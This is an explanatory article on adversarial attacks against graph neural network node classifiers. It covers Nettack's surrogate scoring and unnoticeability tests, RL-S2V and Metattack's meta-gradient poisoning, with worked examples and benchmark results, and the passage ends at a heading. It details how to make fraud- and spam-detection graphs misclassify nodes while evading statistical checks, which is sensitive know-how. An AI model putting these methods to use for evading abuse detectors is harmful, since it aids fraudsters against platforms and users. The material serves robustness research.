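# Adversarial attacks on semi-supervised node classification that uses both graph structure and node features

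## How a node classifier combines edges and features, and what an attacker can change

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Node classification means sorting those nodes into classes, such as papers into research topics or accounts into genuine and fake, when only a few are labelled. Graph neural networks, a common tool for this task, use both the features of each node (the words in a paper, the details in a profile) and the edges between nodes. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the data that makes the model predict wrongly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features, and much later work has kept its definitions.

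People who run spam accounts or sell fake reviews benefit from errors of this kind. Facebook continuously runs an abuse classifier over all its users, and Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, estimated that it cut abusive accounts by 27% beyond those that older methods had already caught. Review fraud fits the task more closely. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, treat reviews as nodes, link the ones that share a user or some other attribute, and train a model to mark each as benign or suspicious. Drawing on earlier field studies, they report that some fraudsters add special characters to a fake review so that its text looks less like spam, which changes features. Others post ordinary reviews or connect to reputable users, which changes edges. *Catching Loosely Synchronized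 Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) also describes the use of hijacked honest accounts, and cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fraudulent accounts followed only 20 others.

These reports describe people using any method that helps them evade detection. None documents a fraudster who computed the most damaging set of changes against a graph neural network. Researchers study such computed attacks, mostly on public datasets of papers and blogs.

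### The task on a citation graph

The Cora dataset, for example, contains 2,708 scientific papers in seven topics, with 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper has a list of 1,433 zeros and ones, which, according to the catalogue entry *CORA*, mark the absence or presence of each word in a fixed dictionary. The papers are the nodes, the words are binary features, the citations are edges and the topics are labels.

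This is an attributed graph, written G = (A, X). With N nodes and D features, the adjacency matrix A is N × N, and its entry A_uv is 1 if a citation links papers u and v and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of D entries per paper. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of citations, so their A is symmetric. They gave their model the words and citations of every paper but the topic labels of only 140 papers (20 per topic), and the model had to predict the other papers' topics.

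Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the one that most attacks take as their first victim. With two layers it is

Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ ).

The product X W₁ first turns each paper's long row of zeros and ones into a shorter vector, using learned weights W₁. Multiplying by Â replaces each paper's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero. The weights W₂ then turn each vector into one score per topic, Â mixes the scores among neighbours once more, and softmax converts them into probabilities, so that Z_vc is the probability that paper v belongs to topic c. W₁ and W₂ are trained to make the known labels likely by minimising the loss L = −Σ ln Z_{v,c_v} over the labelled papers v, where c_v is the known topic of v.

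The matrix Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2) holds the mixing weights. Adding the identity matrix I links every paper to itself, so that its own words stay in the sum. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of each paper's number of links, d, including the self-link. The weight between two linked papers u and v is 1/√(d_u d_v). Kipf and Welling introduced this scaling because repeatedly applying a simpler version could make the numbers grow or vanish.

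The scaling also affects how much an attacker can change by adding an edge. Suppose a paper has three neighbours, so that d = 4 and its own words enter the sum with weight 1/4. An attacker adds an edge from it to a paper that had a single link. The new neighbour's weight is 1/√(5 × 3), about 0.26, and the original paper's own weight falls to 0.20. If the attacker had picked a hub with 99 links instead, the new neighbour's weight would have been only 1/√(5 × 101), or about 0.04. In one round of mixing, a new edge therefore brings in the other node's features and dilutes the existing ones. How much it brings in depends heavily on how many links the other node has.

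Each prediction depends only on papers within two steps, because the classifier mixes vectors twice. The first round combines a paper's features with those of its direct neighbours. The second round combines the resulting vectors, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours. Kipf and Welling note that a model with k such layers draws on the k-step neighbourhood. So once the weights W₁ and W₂ are fixed, changing features can affect a paper's prediction only within two steps of that paper. An edge change must also involve at least one paper within two steps. A paper exactly two steps away is enough, since an extra link raises its d and lowers its weight.

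This averaging improves accuracy when linked papers tend to share a topic, a tendency known as homophily. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) describes the use of neighbours as both a core strength of these models and a major vulnerability.

### Training with the test nodes already present

In the Cora task, the unlabelled papers are the test set, and their words and citations, but not their topics, are in the graph from the start. This is called the transductive setting, and it differs from most machine learning, where the model doesn't see the test examples until training is over. The alternative is the inductive setting, in which the model must classify new nodes that arrive after training.

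Altering a test node also alters the training data. The loss covers only the labelled papers, but the prediction for a labelled paper depends on the words of its unlabelled neighbours, so changing a word in a test paper can change the weights the model learns. Zügner and colleagues conclude that the usual kind of attack, which assumes fixed weights, is unrealistic here because the victim would train on the manipulated graph.

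Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, raise a similar doubt from the defender's side. In the transductive setting, the defender sees the whole clean graph during training, including the test nodes. If the attack comes only after training, the defender can store that graph, ignore any altered version, and predict from the stored copy, which keeps accuracy exactly at its clean level whatever the attacker does. Nobody would deploy this defense, because it would also ignore genuine changes to the graph, but it is perfectly robust under the rules of the test. They also found a similar effect in practice. Earlier work had credited a gain in robustness to adversarial training, which means training on attacked copies of the graph. Most of that gain came from a companion step that used the model's own predictions on the clean test nodes as extra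 labels, which leaked the clean graph into training. *EvA* (2025) repeats the warning and reports transductive results only for completeness.

The objection is strong against attacks after training but much weaker against attacks before training (poisoning), because the victim may never have had a clean copy of the graph to memorise. The transductive setting therefore suits poisoning, and robustness scores on these graphs need more caution when the attack comes after training.

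Changing one node can also cause another to be misclassified, because the two multiplications by Â bring neighbours' features into every prediction. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, treats each picture separately, so once it is trained, an attacker can change its prediction for a picture only by altering that picture. Zügner and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them to change the classification of another account that the fraudster doesn't control.

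### The attacker's choices

A targeted attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes. For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target v₀ from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. The attacker can change only the features of attacker nodes and edges that have an attacker node at one or both ends. In a direct attack the target is the only attacker node, whereas in an influencer attack the target is not an attacker node. As written, the edge rule still lets an influencer attack link an attacker node to the target, which changes the target's own edges. Zügner and Günnemann also state the stricter idea that a node's prediction can change even when none of its own features or edges do.

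The attacker also chooses whether to alter the graph before or after the victim trains. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a single formula for both cases, which distinguishes the graph used for training from the graph used for prediction. The prediction always uses the altered graph. The attack is called evasion if training used the clean graph, and poisoning if training used the altered graph too.

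Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the graph and the training labels. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the parameters, and so trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and uses it to choose the changes. A black-box attacker, as the survey defines it, has neither parameters nor labels, but can still see A and X and query the victim's model for its outputs. Attackers in the grey-box and black-box settings therefore know more than the names suggest. Zügner and Günnemann assume no knowledge of the victim's model, but their attacker sees every feature, every edge and all the training labels, which is far more than someone running fake accounts on a large social network would see. Jin and colleagues therefore classify the attack as grey-box.

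Zügner and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that it measures the worst case, and they also test attackers who see only part of the graph. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-test seven attacks and also use a grey-box setting, on the grounds that full access to a victim's parameters is often unrealistic. I think that is a reasonable compromise for comparing methods, although it reveals little about what an outsider could do.

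An attacker may add or delete edges, alter features, or inject new nodes and connect them to existing ones. Joint attacks, which may change both edges and features, are rare. Of the fourteen entries in the survey's table of representative attacks, only two cover both kinds of change, and most alter edges alone.

### One budget for edges and features

An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph would always win, so every study sets a limit. Zügner and colleagues count both kinds of change against one budget Δ:

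Σ_u Σ_i |X_ui − X′_ui| + Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ.

Here A′ and X′ are the altered matrices. The first sum counts the words that the attacker switched on or off, and the second counts the edges added or removed. The condition u < v ensures that an undirected edge, which appears twice in A, is counted once. Ngo and colleagues still use the same formula in 2026.

The formula counts changing one word the same as changing one citation. This convention has no basis in the data, and adding a word to one's own paper is presumably much easier than removing somebody else's citation. The formula also counts changes only when features are binary. With real-valued features, the first sum measures how far the values moved, so one large change could use as much of the budget as many small ones. Jin and colleagues avoid this by counting changed entries, regardless of the size of each change.

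The budget for a global attack is usually a share of the edges, often 5%. Gosch and colleagues point out that on the citation graph Cora-ML this comes to 798 changes, while the average node has only 5.68 edges, so an attacker who could concentrate the changes in one part of the graph could replace many neighbourhoods completely. Their figure seems to count each edge twice, since the graph has 7,981 edges and 5% of that is 399, but 399 is still about 70 times the average degree. They propose also limiting the changes around each node.

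### Poisoning as two nested optimisations

With the budget in place, Zügner and colleagues can state the targeted poisoning problem exactly. Let c_old be the target's present class, either the true one or the one the model predicts. The attacker looks for the altered graph (A′, X′) within the budget that maximises

max_{c ≠ c_old} ( ln Z*_{v₀,c} − ln Z*_{v₀,c_old} ),

where Z* = f_θ*(A′, X′) and θ* = argmin_θ L(θ; A′, X′).

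In the upper line, the attacker maximizes the log-probability of the most likely class other than c_old minus the log-probability of c_old. When this difference is positive, the classifier no longer assigns the target to c_old. If c_old is the true class, the difference is the negative of the classification margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other), with log-probabilities as the scores.

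The lower line represents the victim's training, where θ stands for the weights W₁ and W₂, and θ* for the weights that training finds on the altered graph. One optimisation is therefore nested inside another, and the victim's weights change every time the attacker considers a different graph. The inner problem is much easier for evasion because training happens once, on the clean graph, and θ* stays fixed while the attacker searches.

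A global attack has the same nested form, but its loss covers many nodes instead of the single target. It is also harder because the attacker doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes and needs a substitute for the loss on them.

Trying every option is infeasible for all but the smallest budgets. A direct attack on one Cora-ML paper can flip any of 2,809 possible edges or 2,879 words, so there are 5,688 candidates for a single change, and testing each one requires training a new model. For two changes, there are about 16 million pairs. Gradient descent is the standard way to avoid such a search, but it works by small continuous steps, and a citation is either present or absent. Practical attacks therefore all rely on some approximation. Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, replaces the victim model with a simplified linear surrogate.

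### The benchmark graphs

Four graphs recur in this literature. The sizes below come from Zügner and Günnemann, and the average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 |
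| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 |

Cora-ML differs from the Cora graph in the example above. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017) extracted it from the original Cora data in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs*. It contains 2,995 papers, but the attack studies keep only its largest connected part. Citeseer also has more than one version. Kipf and Welling used one with 3,327 papers, over a thousand more than in the table. Results for "Cora" or "Citeseer" in two papers may therefore come from different graphs.

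The share of labelled nodes varies too. Kipf and Welling's 20 labels per class come to 5.2% of Cora, 3.6% of their version of Citeseer and 0.3% of PubMed. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes and set half of those aside for validation, as did Ngo and colleagues.

The PubMed dataset consists of papers on diabetes, sorted by the type of the disease. According to LINQS, the research group that distributes it, its features are TF/IDF weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in one paper and rare in the others. Because these weights are not binary, changing a feature in PubMed is not simply a matter of switching a word on or off.

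PolBlogs comes from Lada Adamic and Natalie Glance's *The political blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. election* (2005), which took a single-day snapshot of more than 1,000 liberal and conservative blogs and the links between them. The dataset has no node features, but a GCN needs a feature matrix X to run. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) follows a common workaround and uses the identity matrix, which gives each blog a single feature that no other blog has. This feature identifies the blog but doesn't describe it. Attack results on PolBlogs therefore show only the effect of changing edges, even when the attack can also change features on other datasets.

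## Nettack: choosing edge and feature changes from one budget

Nettack trains one simple surrogate model on the clean graph and keeps its weights fixed, so it doesn't have to train a new model for every candidate graph. It then searches for edge and feature changes that make the surrogate misclassify the target node. The attack succeeds if the victim's model also misclassifies the target after training on the altered graph.

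Nettack's search is therefore an evasion attack on a surrogate model. It does not account for how each change would shift the victim model's learned weights, so only an experiment can show whether the attack still works after retraining.

### The surrogate and its loss

Zügner and colleagues start from the two-layer GCN and remove σ, the step that sets negative numbers to zero. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W = W₁W₂, and the two rounds of mixing merge into Â²:

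Z′ = softmax( Â² X W ).

W_ic is the weight of word i as evidence for class c. The row of Â² for the target v₀ gives each node's weight in the target's prediction, which is zero for nodes more than two steps away. The target's score for class c is therefore a weighted sum over the words of all nodes within two steps.

The softmax can go too. It shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount, which leaves the differences between classes unchanged. What remains is the surrogate loss that the attacker tries to maximise:

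L_s(A, X; W, v₀) = max_{c ≠ c_old} [Â²XW]_{v₀,c} − [Â²XW]_{v₀,c_old}.

This is the same difference as in the nested problem, but with the surrogate's scores instead of the victim's log-probabilities, so raising the loss still means lowering the target's margin.

### Comparing an edge with a word

Even with this simpler loss, the attacker can't try every set of changes, so Nettack builds the set greedily, one change at a time. A scoring function s_struct(e) gives the surrogate loss that would result from adding or removing each allowed edge e. A second function, s_feat(f), does the same for switching each allowed word f on or off at a node. The attacker makes the change with the highest score, updates the graph, and repeats until the budget Δ runs out.

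Both functions return a value of the same loss, so at each step Nettack can compare the best edge change directly with the best word change and make the better one. The attacker doesn't have to divide the budget between the two kinds in advance. However, because the greedy search doesn't look ahead, it can miss a pair of changes that work well only together.

Words are easy to score. With the edges fixed, the target's scores are linear in X, so a gradient gives the effect of a change exactly:

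Υ_ui = [Â²]_{v₀,u} ( W_ic − W_i,c_old ).

Here c is the highest-scoring class other than c_old. The factor [Â²]_{v₀,u} is the weight of node u in the target's prediction, and the bracket measures how much more word i counts towards c than towards c_old. Adding the word to node u helps the attacker if Υ_ui is positive, and removing it helps if Υ_ui is negative and the node has the word. Either change raises the loss by |Υ_ui|, or by more if it lifts a third class above c, a case the formula doesn't cover.

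Edges are harder because they alter the mixing weights, and through them the influence of every node nearby. The product XW stays constant, so the attacker needs only the target's new row of Â². With ã_uk for an entry of A + I, and d counting the self-link as before,

[Â²]_uv = ( 1 / √(d_u d_v) ) Σ_k ã_uk ã_kv / d_k.

The sum covers every node k on a two-step path from u to v, where following a self-link counts as a step. Adding or removing the edge between two nodes m and n changes only d_m, d_n and the paths through m or n. All the other terms of the sum stay as they were. Zügner and colleagues prove an update rule on this basis, which in compact form is

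√(d′_u d′_v) [Â′²]_uv = √(d_u d_v) [Â²]_uv + Σ_{k ∈ {m,n}} ( ã′_uk ã′_kv / d′_k − ã_uk ã_kv / d_k ),

where the primes mark values after the change. The correction has four terms however large the graph is, so each entry takes constant time to update. The running time of the whole attack grows in proportion to Δ · |𝒜| · (N · h + D), where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes and h the number of nodes within two steps of the target. In practice, too, the time that Zügner and colleagues measured rose linearly with the number of edge changes and of attacker nodes.

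### A worked example with four nodes

Consider a graph with four nodes, t, a, c and d, and two edges, t–a and c–d. Nodes t and a have word 1, and c and d have word 2. W is the identity matrix, so word 1 counts only towards class 1 and word 2 only towards class 2. The target is t, whose true class is 1. The attack is direct, so the attacker may change only t's words and edges. No node may lose its last edge. GreatX, a code library for graph attacks, includes a filter for this rule.

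Every node has degree d = 2, counting its self-link. In the target's row of Â², nodes t and a each have weight 0.5, while nodes c and d have weight 0. The target therefore scores 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, so its margin is 1.

| Changes | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add word 2 to t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add edge t–c | 0.729 | 0.358 | 0.371 |
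| Add edges t–c and t–d | 0.619 | 0.529 | 0.090 |
| Add word 2 to t and remove its word 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add edge t–c, then add word 2 to t | 0.729 | 0.747 | −0.018 |

With a budget of one, the attacker's best word change brings the margin to 0.5 and the best edge change brings it to 0.371, so Nettack adds the edge t–c. The new weights in the target's row are 0.389 for t, 0.340 for a, 0.222 for c and 0.136 for d. The edge brings in word 2 from c and d and also dilutes word 1.

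For the next change, adding the edge t–d would lower the margin to 0.090. Adding word 2 to t instead raises the class 2 score by 0.389, the weight of t in its own prediction. This lowers the margin to −0.018, so the surrogate misclassifies t. Neither two edges nor two word changes could have done this. The effects of edge and word changes are not additive, though. Adding the word would have lowered the margin by 0.5 on the clean graph, but it lowers it by only 0.389 after the edge already added, because the extra neighbour also reduces the weight of the target's own words.

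The result depends on the rule against deleting a node's last edge. Without it, the attacker could add t–c and delete t–a, which would leave node a with no edges and bring the margin to −0.090 through edge changes alone.

The example also shows why Nettack computes edge scores exactly. A gradient-based estimate extrapolates from the slope of the loss at the clean graph, as if an edge could be partly present. For t–c that slope is steep and gives an estimated margin of −0.375, which would mean the attack succeeds with a single edge, but the true margin is 0.371. Zügner and colleagues plotted the same comparison for real edges and found that the gradient was often far from the actual change in the loss and sometimes had the wrong sign.

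If the attacker controls a instead of t, edge changes are much less effective. Linking a to c leaves the target's margin at 0.621, because word 2 is now two steps from the target. Adding word 2 to a still brings the margin to 0.5, so the greedy attack would choose that change first. Removing word 1 from a would then bring the margin to 0. The relative effect of edge and word changes therefore depends on which nodes the attacker controls.

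This example leaves out Nettack's co-occurrence test for words, explained below. The test would forbid adding word 2 to t because no node in this graph has both words. It always allows removals, however, and removing word 1 from t after adding the edge gives the same margin of −0.018. The example also leaves out the test on node degrees, which would be meaningless for four nodes.

### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

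People can't inspect a graph with thousands of nodes by eye, as they can a doctored photograph. A budget limits the number of changes but still allows obvious ones, such as adding a word that no paper on the subject uses. Zügner and colleagues therefore accept a change only if it preserves certain statistics of the original graph, with one test for edges and another for words.

The edge test compares the node degrees before and after the attack. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree x falls roughly as x^(−α), a pattern known as a power law. For a list of n degrees that are all at least d_min, the estimate of the exponent is

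α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( d_i / (d_min − ½) ),

where d_i is now the ordinary degree, without the self-link. The log-likelihood of the list, a measure of how well the power law fits it, is

l = n log α + n α log d_min − (α + 1) Σ log d_i.

The test computes l for the original degrees, for the altered degrees, and for both lists pooled together. If one power law describes both lists about as well as two separate ones, the statistic

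Λ = 2 ( l_original + l_altered − l_pooled )

is close to zero. Nettack allows an edge change only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

The 2018 paper has a plus sign before the last term of l, and Zügner and colleagues have since published an erratum changing it to the minus sign shown here. GreatX, which sets d_min to 2, uses the minus sign in one version of its test and still uses the plus sign in another. The error is fairly harmless because, for any d_min of 2 or more, the plus sign can only make Λ larger, so a graph that passes the faulty test also passes the corrected one.

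The threshold of 0.004 comes from an unusual significance level. Statisticians commonly reject the hypothesis that two samples share a distribution when p is below 0.05, which here would mean a Λ above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the critical p at 0.95 instead, arguing that a person looking for manipulation would worry more about missing it than about a false alarm. Two independent lists from the same power law would then fail the test 95% of the time.

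The test is less strict than it sounds, because the two lists are not independent. The altered graph is a copy of the original in which nearly all nodes keep their degree, so Λ starts at zero and changing a few edges moves it very little. The test also covers the whole graph, so it reveals little about the target, whose neighbourhood may have changed completely.

Later work has found tests of this kind weak. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined four of them on Cora, including the degree test. They generated four times as many candidate edges as the attack needed and kept the ones that disturbed the test statistic least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect and became slightly stronger against the degree test. They also report that attacks of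 this kind needed to change more than 10% of the edges before any of the tests reached significance, but they used the customary p of 0.05, so this result doesn't carry over directly to Nettack's much lower threshold. The drop in noticeability scores doesn't depend on a threshold, and it suggests that passing the degree test is poor evidence that a defender would notice nothing.

For words, Zügner and colleagues look at which ones occur together. They build a second graph in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words if at least one paper contains both. Suppose that a paper u originally has the set of words S_u, and that word j has d_j neighbours in the word graph. A random walker starts at one of the paper's words and takes one step. The probability of arriving at a new word i is

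p(i | S_u) = ( 1 / |S_u| ) Σ_{j ∈ S_u} E_ij / d_j,

where E_ij is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add word i only if this probability exceeds half of its largest possible value, which a word would reach if it had occurred with every word in the paper.

Dividing by d_j gives rare, specific words more weight than common ones. Suppose a paper has only two words, one that has occurred with 10 other words and one that has occurred with 1,000. The largest possible probability is ½ (1/10 + 1/1,000) = 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A new word that has occurred with only the first of these has a probability of 0.05 and can be added, while one that has occurred with only the second has a probability of 0.0005 and can't. Removing a word is always allowed because it can't create a new combination. The permitted words depend only on the original data,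 so the attacker can compute them once before the search starts.

The effect shows in the words that Nettack inserted into or removed from Cora papers. In papers on neural networks, the most frequent choices under the test included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which all already appeared in that class dozens of times. Without the test, they included "david", which had never appeared there. In papers on probabilistic models, the unrestricted attack used "chemical". A reader would find the permitted words much less odd, but the test only checks pairs of words, so it can't detect whether a changed abstract still makes sense.

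### How the attack performed

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. For each of five random data splits, they trained the surrogate and selected 40 test nodes that it classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. Each target had a budget of Δ = degree + 2, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. They then trained the victim models ten times on each altered graph and counted how often the models still classified the target correctly.

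On the surrogate, a direct attack on Cora needed about three changes to cause a target to be misclassified when it could change both edges and features. Edge changes alone raised the loss more than feature changes alone, and combining them was more effective than using either alone. The attack succeeded with or without the restrictions imposed by the two tests.

The attack still lowered accuracy on the target nodes when GCNs were retrained on the altered graph. The table gives the share of targets that these GCNs classified correctly.

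| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges to other classes, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The clean figures are below 1 because the targets were selected using the surrogate, and a newly trained GCN doesn't always make the same predictions. Direct attacks succeeded almost every time, whether the GCN kept its original weights or was retrained on the altered graph. The linear surrogate was evidently close enough to the GCN for choosing effective attacks.

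The gradient attack was nearly as good as Nettack on the two citation graphs, even though it changed only edges. On PolBlogs it was far worse, at 0.41 against Nettack's 0.06. PolBlogs has no features to attack, so word changes can't explain the gap. Nettack probably did better there because it scores edges exactly. Random edges also did unusually well on PolBlogs. It has only two classes, so every random edge to the other class pulls the target the same way, whereas on Cora-ML the random neighbours are spread over six wrong topics.

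The results on retrained GCNs don't include versions of Nettack limited to edges or to words, so they can't be used to measure how much the word changes added. The evidence that combining edge and word changes is stronger comes from the surrogate. Some later comparisons leave out feature changes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, restricts Nettack to edge changes so that the comparison is fair to attacks that can only change edges.

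Nettack also transferred to Column Network, a different kind of graph neural network, though less completely. After direct attacks, Column Network's accuracy was 0.17 on Cora-ML, 0.20 on Citeseer and 0.47 on PolBlogs. Nettack also transferred to DeepWalk, which learns node embeddings from edges alone.

The influencer attacks used five attacker nodes, chosen at random from the target's neighbourhood. Besides hijacked accounts, Zügner and colleagues suggest a link farm as a real-life counterpart, while a direct attacker might edit a website or buy followers. On Cora-ML the share of correct answers fell from 0.90 to 0.67, or to 0.64 in the summary that Zügner and colleagues published in 2019. The attack thus caused errors on about a quarter of the targets that would otherwise have been classified correctly, whereas direct attack caused near-total failure. Adding random edges directly to the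 target was at least as effective as the influencer attack. The influencer attack achieved little on PolBlogs, where most blogs have so many neighbours that any five contribute only a small part of the prediction.

The results of direct attacks depend on the size of the budget. A paper with three citations gets a budget of five, which is enough to outnumber its original neighbours with five from another topic. Nodes with more neighbours get proportionally more changes, which probably explains why Zügner and colleagues found that degree made so little difference. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with at most five neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100. When Ngo and colleagues allowed a single change per target on Cora, the misclassification rate after retraining was only 33.5%, although that was still the highest among the attacks they compared in that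 setting.

### Attacking from part of the graph

To test attackers with limited knowledge, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of Cora-ML. They built this subgraph by adding the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reached a chosen size. They trained the surrogate on the subgraph alone, applied the resulting changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

Direct attacks still did considerable damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, though they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Influencer attacks required seeing about 75% of the graph. This makes sense because a direct attacker mostly needs to find a few suitable nodes of another class, while an influencer attacker works through weaker, indirect connections and depends more on choosing the right changes.

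This makes the threat more realistic for direct attacks, but the visible 10% is the most useful part of the graph because it surrounds the target. It contains every node that affects the target's clean prediction, as long as the target's two-step neighbourhood fits inside it. An outsider who saw a random tenth of a social network would be much worse off.

### Which edges Nettack prefers

*DeepInsight* (2021), a study on detecting attacked graphs, found that Nettack tends to link the target to low-degree nodes, whose features carry more weight in a GCN. On PolBlogs, which is denser and has fewer such nodes, Nettack more often increased the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the extended journal version of the Nettack paper, also identifies patterns in the chosen changes and presents them as a first step towards detecting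 attacks.

A defender could look for these patterns, because the degree test doesn't stop an attacker from giving one paper several obscure neighbours.

### Learning an attack from the victim's answers

Nettack doesn't need to query the victim's model. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack developed at about the same time, RL-S2V, which does query the model and learns from its predictions which edges to change. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The reward is +1 if the model misclassifies the target after the last change and −1 if it doesn't. The program picks the two ends of an edge one after the other, so it compares about 2N options for each change instead of about N² pairs.

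RL-S2V can add or delete edges, but for node classification Dai and colleagues allowed it only to delete a single edge within two steps of the target. They did not change features or retrain the victim on the altered graph. On Cora, this one deletion reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, while deleting a random edge reduced it to 78.5%. Trying every permitted deletion would have reduced it to 70.7%, so the learned attack was almost as good as possible under these rules. On a graph of e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes, RL-S2V reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 85.4%.

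These figures aren't directly comparable with Nettack's more severe ones. Dai and colleagues report accuracy over 1,000 test nodes, including those that the GCN already got wrong, while Nettack may make several changes to each of its selected targets. Deleting edges is also a weaker attack, because it can remove evidence for the true class but can't add neighbours with the words of another class. In the four-node example, deleting t–a would leave the target's margin at 1, because its own word still indicates class 1.

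Dai and colleagues chose such a small budget because nodes in these graphs have few neighbours. They worried that deleting two or more edges might change a node's correct label, in which case the classifier's new answer would not be an error. The same worry applies more strongly to Nettack's budget of degree + 2. Edge changes in a citation graph don't raise this problem, since a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks whatever citations somebody adds to it. It is less clear whether an account's correct label changes when it loses its honest contacts and gains fraudulent ones, and neither of Nettack's tests addresses this.

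Many services would notice or limit repeated queries, so Dai and colleagues also trained RL-S2V on one set of Cora papers and applied it to 500 others without further queries. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop that an exhaustive search achieved.

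## Metattack: poisoning the graph to lower accuracy everywhere

Nettack attacks one node at a time and keeps its surrogate's weights fixed. To lower accuracy over a whole graph, an attacker can target the weights, since every prediction uses them. Zügner and Günnemann's attack, which later papers call Metattack, estimates how each edge change would alter the weights the victim model learns. In their main experiments, the attack changes only edges, keeps Nettack's degree test, and never leaves a node without edges.

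### Differentiating through training

A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust. Researchers can tune a hyperparameter by differentiating the result of training with respect to it. This derivative is called a meta-gradient. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter and tune it to make the result worse.

Suppose the surrogate trains by gradient descent with learning rate α:

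θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t; A).

After T steps, the attacker computes a loss L_att(θ_T; A) that should be as high as possible. Its derivative with respect to the graph is

∇_A^meta = ∂L_att/∂A + (∂L_att/∂θ_T) · dθ_T/dA,

where dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train(θ_t; A) ].

The term ∂L_att/∂A is the direct effect of changing an edge while the weights stay fixed. The rest of the gradient is the edge's effect through the weights, which accumulates over training because each step starts from weights that already depend on A. To compute this indirect effect, the attacker stores all T training steps and works backwards through them, a method called unrolling.

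A small example shows why this matters. Each node has one number as its feature. The model adds a node's number to its neighbours' numbers and multiplies the sum by a single weight w. It predicts class 1 if the result is positive and class 2 if it is negative. The graph has three nodes and no edges. Node L has feature 1 and is the only labelled node, with class 1. Node U has feature 1 and belongs to class 1, and node M has feature −2 and belongs to class 2. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss with α = 2 sets w to L's sum, which is 1, and the model then classifies all three nodes correctly.

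Now the attacker links L to M. L's sum becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so training gives w = −1. The model then misclassifies both U and M, although the attacker did not change U or its edges. With w fixed at 1, the new edge would not have affected U, so an attacker who ignored training would have given the edge a score of zero for U.

### From gradients to edge flips

Because edges can't change in small steps, Metattack uses the meta-gradient to give each pair of nodes a score,

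S(u, v) = ∇_uv^meta · (1 − 2A_uv).

The bracket is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a positive score means that flipping the pair should raise the attacker's loss. The attack then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Start the surrogate from random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Flip the allowed pair with the highest score.
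4. Return to the first step with the altered graph.

A budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 399 flips, which means 399 training runs.

Metattack's scores are gradient estimates, so they have errors that Nettack's exact edge scores avoid. Nettack can calculate exact scores only because it keeps the model's weights fixed.

### Replacing the hidden labels

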